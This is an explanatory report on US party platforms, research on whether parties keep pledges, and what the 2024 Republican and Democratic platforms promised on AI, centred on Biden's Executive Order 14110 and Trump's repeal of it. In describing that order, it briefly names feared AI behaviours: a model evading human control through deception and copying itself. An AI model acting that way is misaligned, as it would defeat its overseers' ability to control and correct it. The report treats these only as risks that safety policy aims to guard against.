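# Party platforms and the prospects of AI safety policy in US politics

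## What is a party platform, and what counts as AI safety policy?

A party platform is the statement of aims that a national political party in the United States adopts every four years, at the convention where it nominates its candidate for president. Each position or promise in it is called a plank. Democrats have issued platforms since 1840 and Republicans since 1856, according to Fortune (2020). Platforms have only recently addressed artificial intelligence (AI). According to GZERO Media's summary of the 2024 platforms, Democrats called for more regulation of AI, while Republicans promised to repeal the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed in 2023.

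Republicans won that election, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with Trump due to stay in office until January 2029. People who want government to guard against severe harm from advanced AI therefore have to decide whether to seek one party's backing. A party that adopts their cause brings sponsors in Congress and perhaps, eventually, a president willing to sign a bill. It may also give the other party a reason to object. Whether adoption helps on balance depends partly on what a platform can do, and partly on which of the many things called "AI policy" the party has adopted.

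### Who writes a platform

President Martin Van Buren outlined the first party platform in 1840, with nine Democratic positions in about 500 words, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump's dramatic reshaping of the party* (2024). The 2020 Democratic platform ran to 42,092 words, which Fortune called the longest ever. Lobbyists and advocates all try to get their issues mentioned, according to Michigan Public's *Trump team plans to pare down Republican Party platform ahead of convention* (2024). A cause can therefore get into a long platform because its advocates were persistent, even if nobody close to the candidate cares much about it.

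The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party between conventions, sets out its procedure for writing the platform in advance. The DNC's *2024 Call for the Democratic National Convention* (2024) gave the platform committee 162 seats for the states and territories, which carried 158.25 votes in total, and 25 seats for party leaders and elected officials, with one vote each. State delegations filled their seats in proportion to the support each presidential candidate had won, choosing from names the candidates submitted. A candidate who swept the primaries could therefore fill nearly all the state seats with their own picks. After consulting the platform committee's chairs, the DNC's chair appointed 15 people to draft the platform, who did not have to be members of the committee.

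Anyone may send the committee a written statement and ask to testify at a public hearing. Members who disagree with the committee's text can demand a minority report if they hold a quarter of its votes (about 46). The minority report is an alternative text that goes to the convention's delegates along with the committee's own. For 2028, the rules committee of the DNC (2026) recommended the same arrangements, with twenty minutes of floor debate on each minority report and then a vote.

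Delegates rarely change the platform much. WHYY's *Democrats approve a platform that mentions Biden’s ‘second term’* (2024) described the 2024 vote as "largely ceremonial". Delegates approved a platform of more than 90 pages that still referred repeatedly to Biden's second term, a month after he had left the race.

Republicans give each state and territory two seats on their platform committee, one for a man and one for a woman, which made 112 delegates in 2024. That year Trump's aides wrote the text, and the party closed the committee's meeting to the press. Michigan Public reported that the campaign worried Democrats and the media could use an unwieldy platform against it. According to WORLD's *How the GOP cut 50 pages from its platform in a day*, members were seated by 9 a.m., Trump phoned at 9:45 to endorse a text he had worked on himself, and the committee adopted it by noon. The process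 had formerly taken a week. NBC Chicago reported that the vote was 84 to 18. The full convention approved the platform the following week, according to NTD's *GOP Quickly Approves Trump-Influenced Platform at Convention* (2024).

The result was 16 pages long, compared with 66 for the 2016 platform. A sentence on AI in a 16-page text that the candidate edited is probably better evidence of his intentions than a sentence in a 90-page text that a committee assembled for somebody else, but it is weaker evidence of what the rest of the party thinks.

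### Why it binds nobody

No law obliges anyone to carry out a platform. A party is a private association, and its convention cannot legislate or order officials to act. Presidential candidates don't have to follow the platform, though according to the Monitor it is usually a good indicator of how a party hopes to govern. Members of Congress have even less reason to feel bound. They win their own primaries and raise much of their own money, and most had no part in the drafting. A senator who votes against a plank risks little more than the anger of colleagues and voters.

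The Republicans showed in 2020 how little a party formally needs a platform. In June, Trump called for a new and updated one, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2020*. But the pandemic had shrunk the party's convention in Charlotte, and the Republican National Committee (RNC) decided that a small group of delegates should not write a new platform for everyone else. The RNC's *Resolution Regarding the Republican Party Platform* (2020) kept the 2016 platform in use, putting off any new one until 2024 and ruling out of order any motion to amend the old text. It also pledged enthusiastic support for "the President's America-first agenda".

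In its resolution, the RNC also argued that each platform is a product of its moment and that a party's priorities, not its "political rhetoric", guide it afterwards. Masket, a political scientist, objected that planks are how people work out what a party's priorities are. As far as he could tell, no mass national party had declined to adopt a platform since such parties began in the early 1800s. Masket better describes what platforms are for, but the RNC was right about enforcement, since skipping the platform broke no rule that anyone could sue over.

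### What happens in midterm years

Presidential nominating conventions draft the party platforms, so the parties do not write new ones for midterm elections. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* named one "quasi-exception", the Contract with America of 1994. Newt Gingrich, then a Republican congressman from Georgia, unveiled it about six weeks before the vote. It listed things House Republicans would do with a majority, including term limits for Congress, a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution and welfare reform. Republicans gained 54 House seats and Gingrich became speaker. Dupree (2025), in *Could Democrats channel Newt Gingrich with ‘Pledge to America?’*, recalls that the party failed to enact some of it. Welfare reform did become law, through a deal with President Bill Clinton, a Democrat.

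The Contract came from candidates for one chamber, and no convention voted on it, so it was narrower than a platform. It was also more useful in one respect, because the candidates who made the promises would themselves bring the bills to a vote.

Both parties considered holding a midterm convention in 2026, but the Democrats decided against it. The RNC changed its rules in January to permit one, by a unanimous vote according to the Washington Examiner's *RNC takes first step toward greenlighting Trump's midterm convention* (2026), and Republicans met in Dallas in September. They did not write a platform there. Landers, Adams and Midura's *What to expect from the GOP's first-ever midterm convention* reported as the convention opened that its focus was Trump and his party's accomplishments. WYSO's *Empty seats, socialism and Trump dominate the Republican midterm convention* (2026) reported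 afterwards that speakers had put personal attacks ahead of policy.

MS NOW's *Democrats mull putting forward their own ‘Contract with America’* reported that House Democrats also discussed a Contract of their own. By October they had a plan for their first 100 days. The New Indian Express' *House Democrats plan first 100-days agenda if they sweep to power* listed its opening items as health insurance subsidies, Medicaid, the war with Iran and tariffs. The five working groups behind the plan dealt with the cost of living, and none had AI as its subject.

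At the end of 2026, the parties' most recent platform language on AI dates from the summer of 2024. Democrats will not replace theirs before their next convention, which CBS News reported is scheduled for August 7 to 10, 2028.

### Planks, agendas and reputations

A written plank, a candidate's own agenda and the public's habit of linking an issue with a party can be completely different, though they are easy to confuse. In 2020 Republicans adopted no new platform, but the Trump campaign published a 49-point agenda the same weekend, as Washington Examiner (2020) noted. In 2024 the Democratic platform described Joe Biden's plans even though Vice President Kamala Harris had replaced him as the candidate, and she had outlined only a few specific positions of her own. Trump's platform that year, by contrast, was nearly identical to his own agenda.

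Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" for the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. A platform plank does not create that belief. The Democrats' 2024 platform called for AI regulation, but less than three months before the 2026 midterms, an Axios column complained that the party had still not articulated a vision for AI and that voters had "no idea" what most Democrats wanted to do about regulating AI models. It added that people tend to know what Republicans would do from watching Trump govern for eighteen months. This is one columnist's judgement, not backed by a survey, but it is what one would expect, since few voters read platforms and many see what a president does.

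The distinction matters to anyone seeking a party's backing, because a win in the drafting committee is only of the first kind. It gives advocates a sentence to quote to politicians later, but the candidate may never mention it.

### What AI safety policy covers

AI safety policy consists of rules and institutions meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out destructive cyberattacks, or act outside its developers' control. Most AI safety policy targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

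The instruments of AI safety policy are fairly concrete. In testing, the developer, a government body or outside experts try to get a model to behave dangerously, ideally before its release. In an audit, an independent party checks whether a company follows the safety procedures it claims to follow. Incident reporting requires a company to tell an agency when something has gone badly wrong. The most forceful instrument lets an official order a developer to delay or withdraw a model. A politician can honestly claim to support AI safety while backing only a duty to report, which gives the government information but no power to halt a model.

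Many other policies share the same label. Some address software that discriminates, for instance in hiring or lending, and others address workers whom AI displaces. Child-protection bills restrict what chatbots may say to minors. Data center policy is largely about electricity bills, water and land, and Axios thought the link between data centers and electricity costs was the only part of AI that ranked high with most voters. All of these policies may be worth pursuing, but a legislature could pass strong laws in every one of these areas and still leave frontier models untested.

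Politicians often bundle AI safety with other AI issues. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* (2024) described Biden's executive order on AI as an attempt to prevent algorithmic discrimination, reduce the harm from job losses and protect privacy. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Republicans promised to repeal the whole order, including this requirement, because they said it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas". GZERO Media pointed out that their platform gave no specifics about the harm. The plank alone doesn't show whether Republicans objected to the safety tests or to the provisions on discrimination.

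After the midterms, Democrats again combined AI guardrails with data center policy. Representative Ted Lieu of California promised "reasonable guardrails on AI, and specifically data centers" in the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). A bill that addressed only power prices could largely fulfill that promise.

The line between AI safety policy and other AI policy is not always clear. A law on children's chatbots might require audits and incident reports, and an agency that learned to handle those could later use that experience to oversee more dangerous systems. A sensible test is to ask what duty a text places on the developer of a frontier model and what harm that duty is meant to prevent.

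### Four forms of policy, and who can undo them

The same safety test can rest on a company's promise, a presidential order, an act of Congress or a state law. Later politicians can undo some of these much more easily than others.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at the government's request | The company, whenever it likes |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president, alone; Congress, by statute; a court |
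| Federal statute | Congress and the president | A later Congress and president; a court |
| State law | A state's legislature and governor | The same state; Congress, by overriding it; a court |

Voluntary commitments are quick because they don't require a vote, but companies tend to keep them only while they find them convenient or fear something worse. An executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, has more weight but works only through powers that Congress has already granted. A president can tell agencies to test the models they buy, but cannot create a licensing system for AI companies. The next president can also revoke the order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025.

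A statute is harder to get. A minority of senators can block a vote on most bills through the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. The president can then veto whatever passes, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. Members of Congress can get around some of this by attaching measures to must-pass bills, such as the annual spending and defence acts, which both parties need. KJZZ's *After sweeping midterm wins, here's what Democrats hope to get done* (2026) reported that Trump had wavered between promising to be "Mr. Veto" and offering to work with Democrats.

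The same hurdles protect a statute once it passes, because a repeal has to clear them too. But they protect the statute's text better than its effect. A hostile administration can leave an agency without staff or decline to enforce the law, and Congress can cut the agency's budget without amending the act. Policy durability therefore means that a policy both stays in force and keeps its effect after its makers lose power.

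The president can sue a state or put pressure on it, but he cannot repeal its laws by order. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, but an ordinary bill to do so can be filibustered. A minority of 41 senators can therefore block a federal safety law or a federal ban on state safety laws.

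## How often do platform promises become policy?

Parties that win office keep most of their specific promises, at least in part, although no law obliges them to carry out their platforms. Political scientists have tested this by measuring pledge fulfilment, the share of a party's testable promises that it later carries out, wholly or in part.

### How researchers score a promise

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) is the largest comparison, covering more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries, including the United States. An earlier manuscript (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and explains the method in detail.

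First, a researcher reads the platform and picks out every statement that commits the party to a specific action or outcome. "We will" counts, and so do "we support" and "we favor" if the support is unequivocal. The statement must also be testable, meaning that someone could later use evidence to argue that the promise was or wasn't kept. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" fails this test. A promise to make AI "safe" would presumably fail too, but a promise to make developers report serious incidents would pass.

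The researcher then checks laws, decrees, budgets and other records, and marks each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. Finally, the researcher compares parties that won executive office with parties that lost, because some policies would have been adopted whoever won.

People applying these rules mostly agree, though less about what counts as a pledge than about whether a party kept it. When nine researchers identified pledges in part of a Canadian Conservative manifesto, pairs of them agreed on about 74% of the pledges on average. Seven researchers then judged the outcome of 40 pledges from eight countries, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time. The second figure probably slightly overstates the method's reliability, because all seven used the same evidence, selected by a specialist on each country.

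The bigger weakness of these pledge counts is that they weight every pledge equally and usually treat partial fulfilment as success. Donald Trump promised in 2016 to cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 15%, and Congress cut it to 21%, which most people would call substantial progress. But a party that promised compulsory audits of frontier models and delivered a much weaker reporting rule might also get credit for partial fulfilment, even though the missing audits could be what mattered most for AI safety.

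### What the counts show

The American political scientist Gerald Pomper began by asking whether platforms contained anything worth testing. In *If Elected, I Promise* (1967), he analysed US platforms from 1944 to 1964 and found little rhetoric and fairly specific pledges, particularly where a party was offering benefits to some group. Payne (2013), in *If Elected, I [Still] Promise*, applied Pomper's coding to the platforms of 1980 to 2008 and concluded that the parties still offered voters distinct choices. Pomper also did one of the earliest studies of whether US parties kept their pledges, and Thomson and colleagues built on his approach.

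In the 2016 manuscript, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. For British governments, the figure was 494 of 575, or 86%. In the published article, Thomson and colleagues put the average for the US president's party at over 60%, about the same as for some parties in European coalitions. Naurin, Royed and Thomson (2019) likewise concluded that governing parties mostly do not break their promises in *Party Mandates and Democracy*, a book from the same project with a chapter on each country.

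Yet in 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey cited by Thomson and colleagues, more people disagreed than agreed that elected representatives try to keep their promises.

An earlier study, Royed's *Testing the Mandate Model in Britain and the United States* (1996), tracked specific pledges from the Reagan and Thatcher years and found the same gap between the two countries. Policy moved to the right in both, but the British Conservatives fulfilled more of their pledges than either American party did. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass a bill over the opposition's objections, whereas Reagan needed votes from a House of Representatives that Democrats controlled. He got certain tax cuts, deregulation and tighter rules for food stamps, but not a lower minimum wage for young people or tax credits for private school tuition.

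Thomson and colleagues estimated that the odds of a pledge being fulfilled were about 62% lower in the United States than in the other countries studied, after controlling for factors such as economic growth and how long a government lasted. At those odds, if a party elsewhere would keep 80% of its pledges, an otherwise similar American party would keep about 60%. The United States was the only presidential system in the data, so the difference could be due to the presidency or to something else about American politics. When they compared only single-party governments, the estimate was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance.

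US parties that lost the White House also saw a relatively high share of their pledges fulfilled. In most of the years studied, they held a majority in Congress, as Democrats will from January 2027, and could pass or bargain for some of what they wanted. Sometimes both parties had promised the same thing, or a president adopted an opponent's popular idea. This makes it harder to attribute everything a winning party does to its platform.

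### Trump and Biden

The 2016 manuscript covers American governments only from 1977 to 2001, and Congress has become much more polarized since. For recent presidents, the best-known counts of kept promises come from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. It scores candidates' campaign promises instead of party platforms, and its reporters choose which promises to follow. PolitiFact rates promises by measurable outcomes, regardless of how hard the president tried to keep them.

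Donald Trump kept 25 of 102 promises in his first term, compromised on 23 and broke 54, according to *Trump's term ends with half of his campaign promises unachieved* (Greenberg, 2021). Joe Biden kept 33 of 99, compromised on 32 and broke 34, according to *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025). If compromises count as partial fulfilment, Trump at least partly fulfilled 47% of his promises and Biden 66%. Barack Obama kept about half of his and compromised on about half of the rest, but PolitiFact tracked more than 500 of his promises over two terms, many of them very small, and a president can score higher by making easier promises.

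PolitiFact is tracking another 75 promises for Trump's second term. In February 2026, PBS reported that nearly a third had stalled, partly because Congress had not acted. Trump had told a Detroit audience in January that he had kept them all.

The White House has its own list, which Tulsa Today's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026) reprinted in November. It contains 127 promises and presents all of them as kept. It can't be used to compute a fulfilment rate because it leaves out the failures. Independent coders would also reject some of the entries. One "promise" is a campaign remark about missing migrant children that ends by urging people to vote. Another is a pledge to send troops to the border, which Trump made on the day he took office, January 20, 2025, and which the White House says he kept that same day.

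### Does control of Congress matter?

Thomson and colleagues found that, across the countries they studied, single-party governments without a legislative majority kept about as many pledges as those with one. Swedish minority governments at least partly fulfilled 87% of theirs. This is surprising, because one would expect a party that holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress to keep far more promises than a party facing a hostile Congress.

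This offers little reassurance to an American president, because most of the minority governments outside the United States held the pivotal votes in the middle of their parliaments and could seek partners on either side. A president whose opponents run Congress has only one party to negotiate with. The manuscript also counts only one American government, Jimmy Carter's, as having a legislative majority. It classifies Bill Clinton's first term as a minority government, even though Democrats held both chambers for its first two years. The study therefore provides little evidence about unified government in the United States.

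Biden's record suggests that unified control helps more with budget bills than with other kinds of law. Jacobson and Putterman found that he secured major legislation in his first two years, when Democrats held both chambers, and got little done after Republicans took the House. Two of his biggest laws, the American Rescue Plan Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, passed through reconciliation, a Senate procedure that lets a simple majority pass certain budget bills. Even then he needed every Democratic senator, including two centrists who demanded changes. Most of his other promised laws needed 60 votes in the Senate. He failed to deliver the assault weapons ban, the $15 minimum wage and the path to citizenship for nearly 11 million people that he had promised.

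Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass bills on taxes, spending and debt by simple majority. A law requiring developers to test frontier models before release would not normally qualify, so a party with 52 or 53 senators would still need votes from the other party to overcome a filibuster. Winning both Congress and the White House therefore helps a party less in passing AI safety policy than in passing tax policy.

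### Why some promises are easier to keep

Promises to leave policy unchanged are the most likely to be kept, because new laws are hard to pass. Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partly kept 671 of 755 such pledges, or 89%, and the rate varied little between types of government. Excluding these pledges, which leaves only promises to change something, lowers the fulfilment rate from 59% to 56%.

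A promise to undo a predecessor's executive action is nearly as easy to keep, since a signature is often enough. Biden used executive orders to end Trump's restrictions on travel from several Muslim-majority countries and to rejoin the World Health Organization. Greenberg found that Trump, too, was best at keeping promises where he could act alone, such as leaving trade talks and the Paris climate agreement. In *Campaign Promises to Public Policy* (2024), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Ergul found that Trump had kept his promises in the areas voters cared most about mainly through executive directives.

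Presidents usually need more legal authority and cooperation to create a policy by executive action than to end one. The Supreme Court blocked Biden's attempt at broad student debt cancellation. His administration allowed Florida to import cheaper prescription drugs, but the state had not done so by January 2025.

In their 2024 platforms, Republicans promised to repeal an executive order on AI, which a president can do alone, while Democrats wanted more AI regulation, much of which would need new law. Republicans would therefore have been more likely to keep their promise even if both parties had been equally sincere and equally successful at the polls.

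### Does the platform cause the policy?

Platforms could have a high fulfilment rate either because they lead politicians to act or because they merely record what politicians already meant to do. Trump's 2024 platform was nearly identical to his own agenda, so the platform probably contributes little to his decisions to act on it.

Comparing winning parties with losing ones shows that holding office helps a party get what it wants, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the winners would have had an advantage without a platform too.

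Better evidence would come from comparing proposals that the platform committee narrowly adopted with ones it narrowly rejected, where both had similar support inside the party before the convention. If the party later enacted the adopted ones more often, the platform itself probably made a difference. Researchers could also compare the positions of members of Congress on an issue before and after their party adopted a plank on it. Interviews and internal papers might show whether a platform commitment led officials to pursue a policy they would otherwise have dropped.

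Republicans wrote no new platform in 2020, and in 2024 Democrats adopted one that described the plans of a candidate who had already withdrawn. Either case might have shown how a president governs without a platform of their own, but each party lost that year's presidential election.

None of the fulfilment studies here supplies the missing comparison. Thomson and colleagues instead tried to explain why some governments keep more pledges than others. They also describe research linking how much parties and candidates emphasize an issue to later spending or legislative activity, but politicians who care about an issue will both talk about it and legislate on it, which could explain the link. Events can also upset these priorities. According to an article published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2018), Democrats promised major reforms on health care, climate change and immigration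 in August 2008, three weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed. Congress passed the health reform in 2010, but the climate and immigration bills failed.

Experimental evidence supports one part of the causal story, that voters punish broken promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, Thomson and Schneider (2026) presented Americans with politicians who had either kept or broken a clear promise. Respondents punished those who broke it, even when told that international constraints had made it hard to keep. Fear of this reaction could lead a party to go through with a policy it would rather drop. But the researchers told respondents about the promise, and few real voters will know that a platform contains a sentence on AI audits. Thomson and Schneider also found that respondents punished politicians less for breaking a vague promise than a precise one. A party with doubts about a policy therefore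 has good reason to be vague, and an advocate who settles for a vague plank gives up much of the leverage that a precise one might have provided.

Organised groups inside the party may be better enforcers than voters. Thomson and colleagues point out that factions seek pledges to commit their leaders to a policy, and a faction will notice if the leaders forget. But a loyal faction may get a promise that nobody expects to keep. In its platforms, the Republican Party regularly pledged a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have required unrealistically large majorities in Congress. The pledge let party leaders show a key group of supporters that they were on its side while giving up very little.

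My best guess is that platforms mostly record intentions, and occasionally strengthen them when a plank is precise and an organised group is ready to complain. Fulfilment rates can't confirm this guess about the mechanism.

### Kept promises that did not last

Pledge studies measure what a government did about its campaign promises after the election, but not whether the resulting policies were still in place ten years later. A president can therefore get full credit for an executive order as well as for a lasting statute.

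Sometimes a president gets credit for enacting a promised policy and his successor gets credit for reversing it. Greenberg cites Trump's travel restrictions as a notable example of using executive action to keep his promises. Four years later, PolitiFact counted Biden's decision to rescind them as a promise kept. PolitiFact gave the same rating to Biden's return to the World Health Organization, but Trump ordered the United States out again on the first day of his second term.

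Legislation can be short-lived as well. Biden promised a tax credit of up to $8,000 for child care, and Congress enacted one in 2021 that lasted a year.

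## What did the 2024 platforms promise on AI, and what became of it?

Republicans promised in 2024 to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump did so on the day he returned to the White House. Democrats, who lost the election, had mostly promised more money for AI safety work already under way.

### The Republican promise

The Republican Party (2024) devoted two sentences of its platform to AI, in the chapter on the economy, between cryptocurrency and space. In the first, it promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". None of the twenty headline promises at the front of the platform mentioned AI.

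Trump had made the promise long before his party did. On December 2, 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, he held a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa (Barton 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). "When I'm reelected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order," he told the crowd, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. In the same sentence he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one". He also claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech.

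The rally probably explains why "Free Speech" appears in the platform, although Biden's order had little to do with censorship. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) noted that the order encouraged watermarks and standards for AI-generated content but did not otherwise address how social media companies moderate posts.

"Human Flourishing" is harder to explain. Trump did not clarify the phrase in his long acceptance speech, the Center for AI Policy noted in *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024). The Center, an advocacy group that wanted binding AI safety laws, could only suggest the Vatican and the Chicago school of economics as possible sources. Defense One reported that the Republican National Committee also did not explain which AI policies the party supported.

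The party's committee adopted the text on July 8, 2024, and the convention's delegates adopted it on July 15, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The promise to repeal the order had first been made seven months earlier.

### The Democratic promises

Democrats wrote much more about AI. In the copy of their platform on the website DemRulz, the passage comes in a chapter on Biden's "unity agenda", alongside opioids, cancer and the care of veterans. They introduced these as challenges that Americans have in common. When delegates approved the platform on August 19, Republicans had been formally committed to repealing Biden's AI order for a month. (Miller and Iyer (2024), in *US Election*, put the Democratic vote on the following evening, but WHYY reported that it took place on the Monday.)

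The passage begins with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and then mostly describes what Biden had already done. Democrats took credit for creating the AI Safety Institute at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wrote that the institute's job was to set standards for "extensive testing of powerful AI models to ensure safety before public release".

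This is the strongest language on AI safety in either platform, but it describes Biden's record and isn't a promise. For a second term, Democrats promised to invest in the institute so it could write guidelines, benchmarks and best practices for evaluating dangerous capabilities. They also promised to prioritize funding for AI safety research, ban voice impersonations and strengthen protections in sectors such as health care and finance, but they did not promise to require any company to test a model.

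The Center for AI Policy criticised this in *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024). It thought Democrats understood the danger but were relying on voluntary guidelines, which companies could ignore. It found no apparent means of enforcing any of the promises except the ban on voice impersonations. The Center argued that nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to keep airplanes in the air, and that if companies are free to choose, at least one will race ahead for profit and fame. It wanted Congress to require all developers to build AI safely, and noted that four senators in the Democratic caucus already accepted the need for mandatory evaluations by outside experts.

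The criticism describes the promises fairly, but Democrats deserve more credit for what was already in force. Biden's order required companies to report their safety tests, and a Democratic president would presumably have kept it. But Democrats never promised to write that requirement into a statute, even though Trump had been promising to cancel the order since 2023.

In the passage of her convention speech that GZERO Media quoted, Kamala Harris promised that America would lead the world on space and AI and that America, "not China", would win the competition for the century.

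### What was in Biden's order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Democrats later copied the phrase "promise and peril" from its first sentence.

The main duty on companies applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: a model might help people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

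Biden told the Commerce Department to make the developers of these models report regularly to the government. The reports had to cover their training plans and security, who held each model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Developers had to disclose alarming results, but this requirement gave officials no power to stop a model's release.

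Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report that too. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The amount of computation used in training is a crude guide to a model's danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

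Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called this a significant overreach, arguing that the Act is narrow in scope and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, quoted in Defense One, defended the order as largely a way to gather information.

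One part of the order is hard to call left-wing. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Those rules were to build on Trump's order of January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

Most of the rest of the order assigned work to federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write safety guidelines. The Energy Department had to develop tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI every year. But Biden also committed all agencies to "advancing equity and civil rights" in their AI policies, and to giving workers a say in how employers use AI. Somebody who disliked those commitments could easily oppose the whole order, including the tests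 for biological threats.

### The repeal

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. It was the 59th of 78 Biden-era actions listed for revocation in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the introduction, Trump attacked diversity programmes, immigration policy and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

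Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it national policy to keep and extend American dominance in AI, for the sake of "human flourishing", a competitive economy and the country's security. The phrase "human flourishing" had appeared in the platform, and the order didn't define it either. Trump also wanted AI systems to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

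The administration has given conflicting accounts of which order made the revocation. On January 23, in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House credited that day's order and said Trump was "fulfilling his promise". Trump gave the same account in a later order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed with the text of *Initial Rescissions*, the White House correctly attributed the revocation to the order of January 20.

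The January announcement also makes the Republicans' objections clearer than their platform did. The White House complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development and of burdensome requirements for companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, described two complaints from the administration, burdens on American companies and ideological bias. Republicans therefore objected to more than the provisions on discrimination.

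### What outlived the order

Before the election, people who followed the order closely disagreed about how much a repeal would matter. According to Defense One, an unnamed source at a technology trade association told the news site Nextgov/FCW that many of the deadlines had already passed, so apart from ending the reporting duty, a repeal would "likely be inconsequential". Kaushik worried more, because without the reports officials would lack the information they needed to design good laws. Both had a point, since the reporting duty was only one part of a very long order but gave the government the most information about frontier models.

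That duty lapsed. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require the reports regularly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could try to use it the same way, and would face the same objection about overreach.

Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to bring two of its memoranda into line with his policy, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The office replaced both in April 2025, but the new versions still told agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them.

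Regulations that agencies had already completed were better protected. One applied nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems. Kaushik explained that an agency has to go through a formal rulemaking process to withdraw a final rule, so a president cannot do it with a signature alone. Trump's order of January 23 directed agencies that could not immediately withdraw or change a measure to grant every exemption it permitted in the meantime, so a rule can remain in effect while fewer people have to follow it.

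NIST's published guidance had always been voluntary, so the repeal did not change its legal status, and developers could keep using it. The AI Safety Institute also continued under a new name.

Trump did not revoke everything Biden had done on AI. Biden's order on AI infrastructure stayed in force until July 23, 2025, according to notes to the US Code on the legal website CounselStack. Biden had also issued a national security memorandum that defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Trump did not revoke the memorandum on his first day, but ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due within 45 days. The emergency declaration behind the planned rules for cloud companies also remained in effect, as Trump told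 Congress in March.

### Scoring the promises

Political scientists who count how many promises were kept first exclude the ones nobody could test. Applying this method to the main AI promises in each platform gives the following result.

| Party | Promise | Testable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Repeal Biden's AI order | Yes | Kept on January 20, 2025 |
| Republican | Support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" | No | No score |
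| Democratic | Invest in the AI Safety Institute | Yes, from its budget | No chance to act |
| Democratic | Ban voice impersonations | Yes | No chance to act |
| Democratic | Prioritise funding for AI safety research | Barely, without an amount | No chance to act |
| Democratic | Strengthen protections in critical sectors | Partly, since almost any new protection would count | No chance to act |
| Democratic | Continue to advocate safe and secure AI | No | No score |
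| Democratic | Give workers a voice and a fair share of the gains | No | No score |

Republicans kept their only testable promise. The phrase "in its place" might generously be read as a second promise, to replace Biden's order with another policy, which Executive Order 14179 would have kept. This perfect record rests on one or two promises that needed only Trump's signature.

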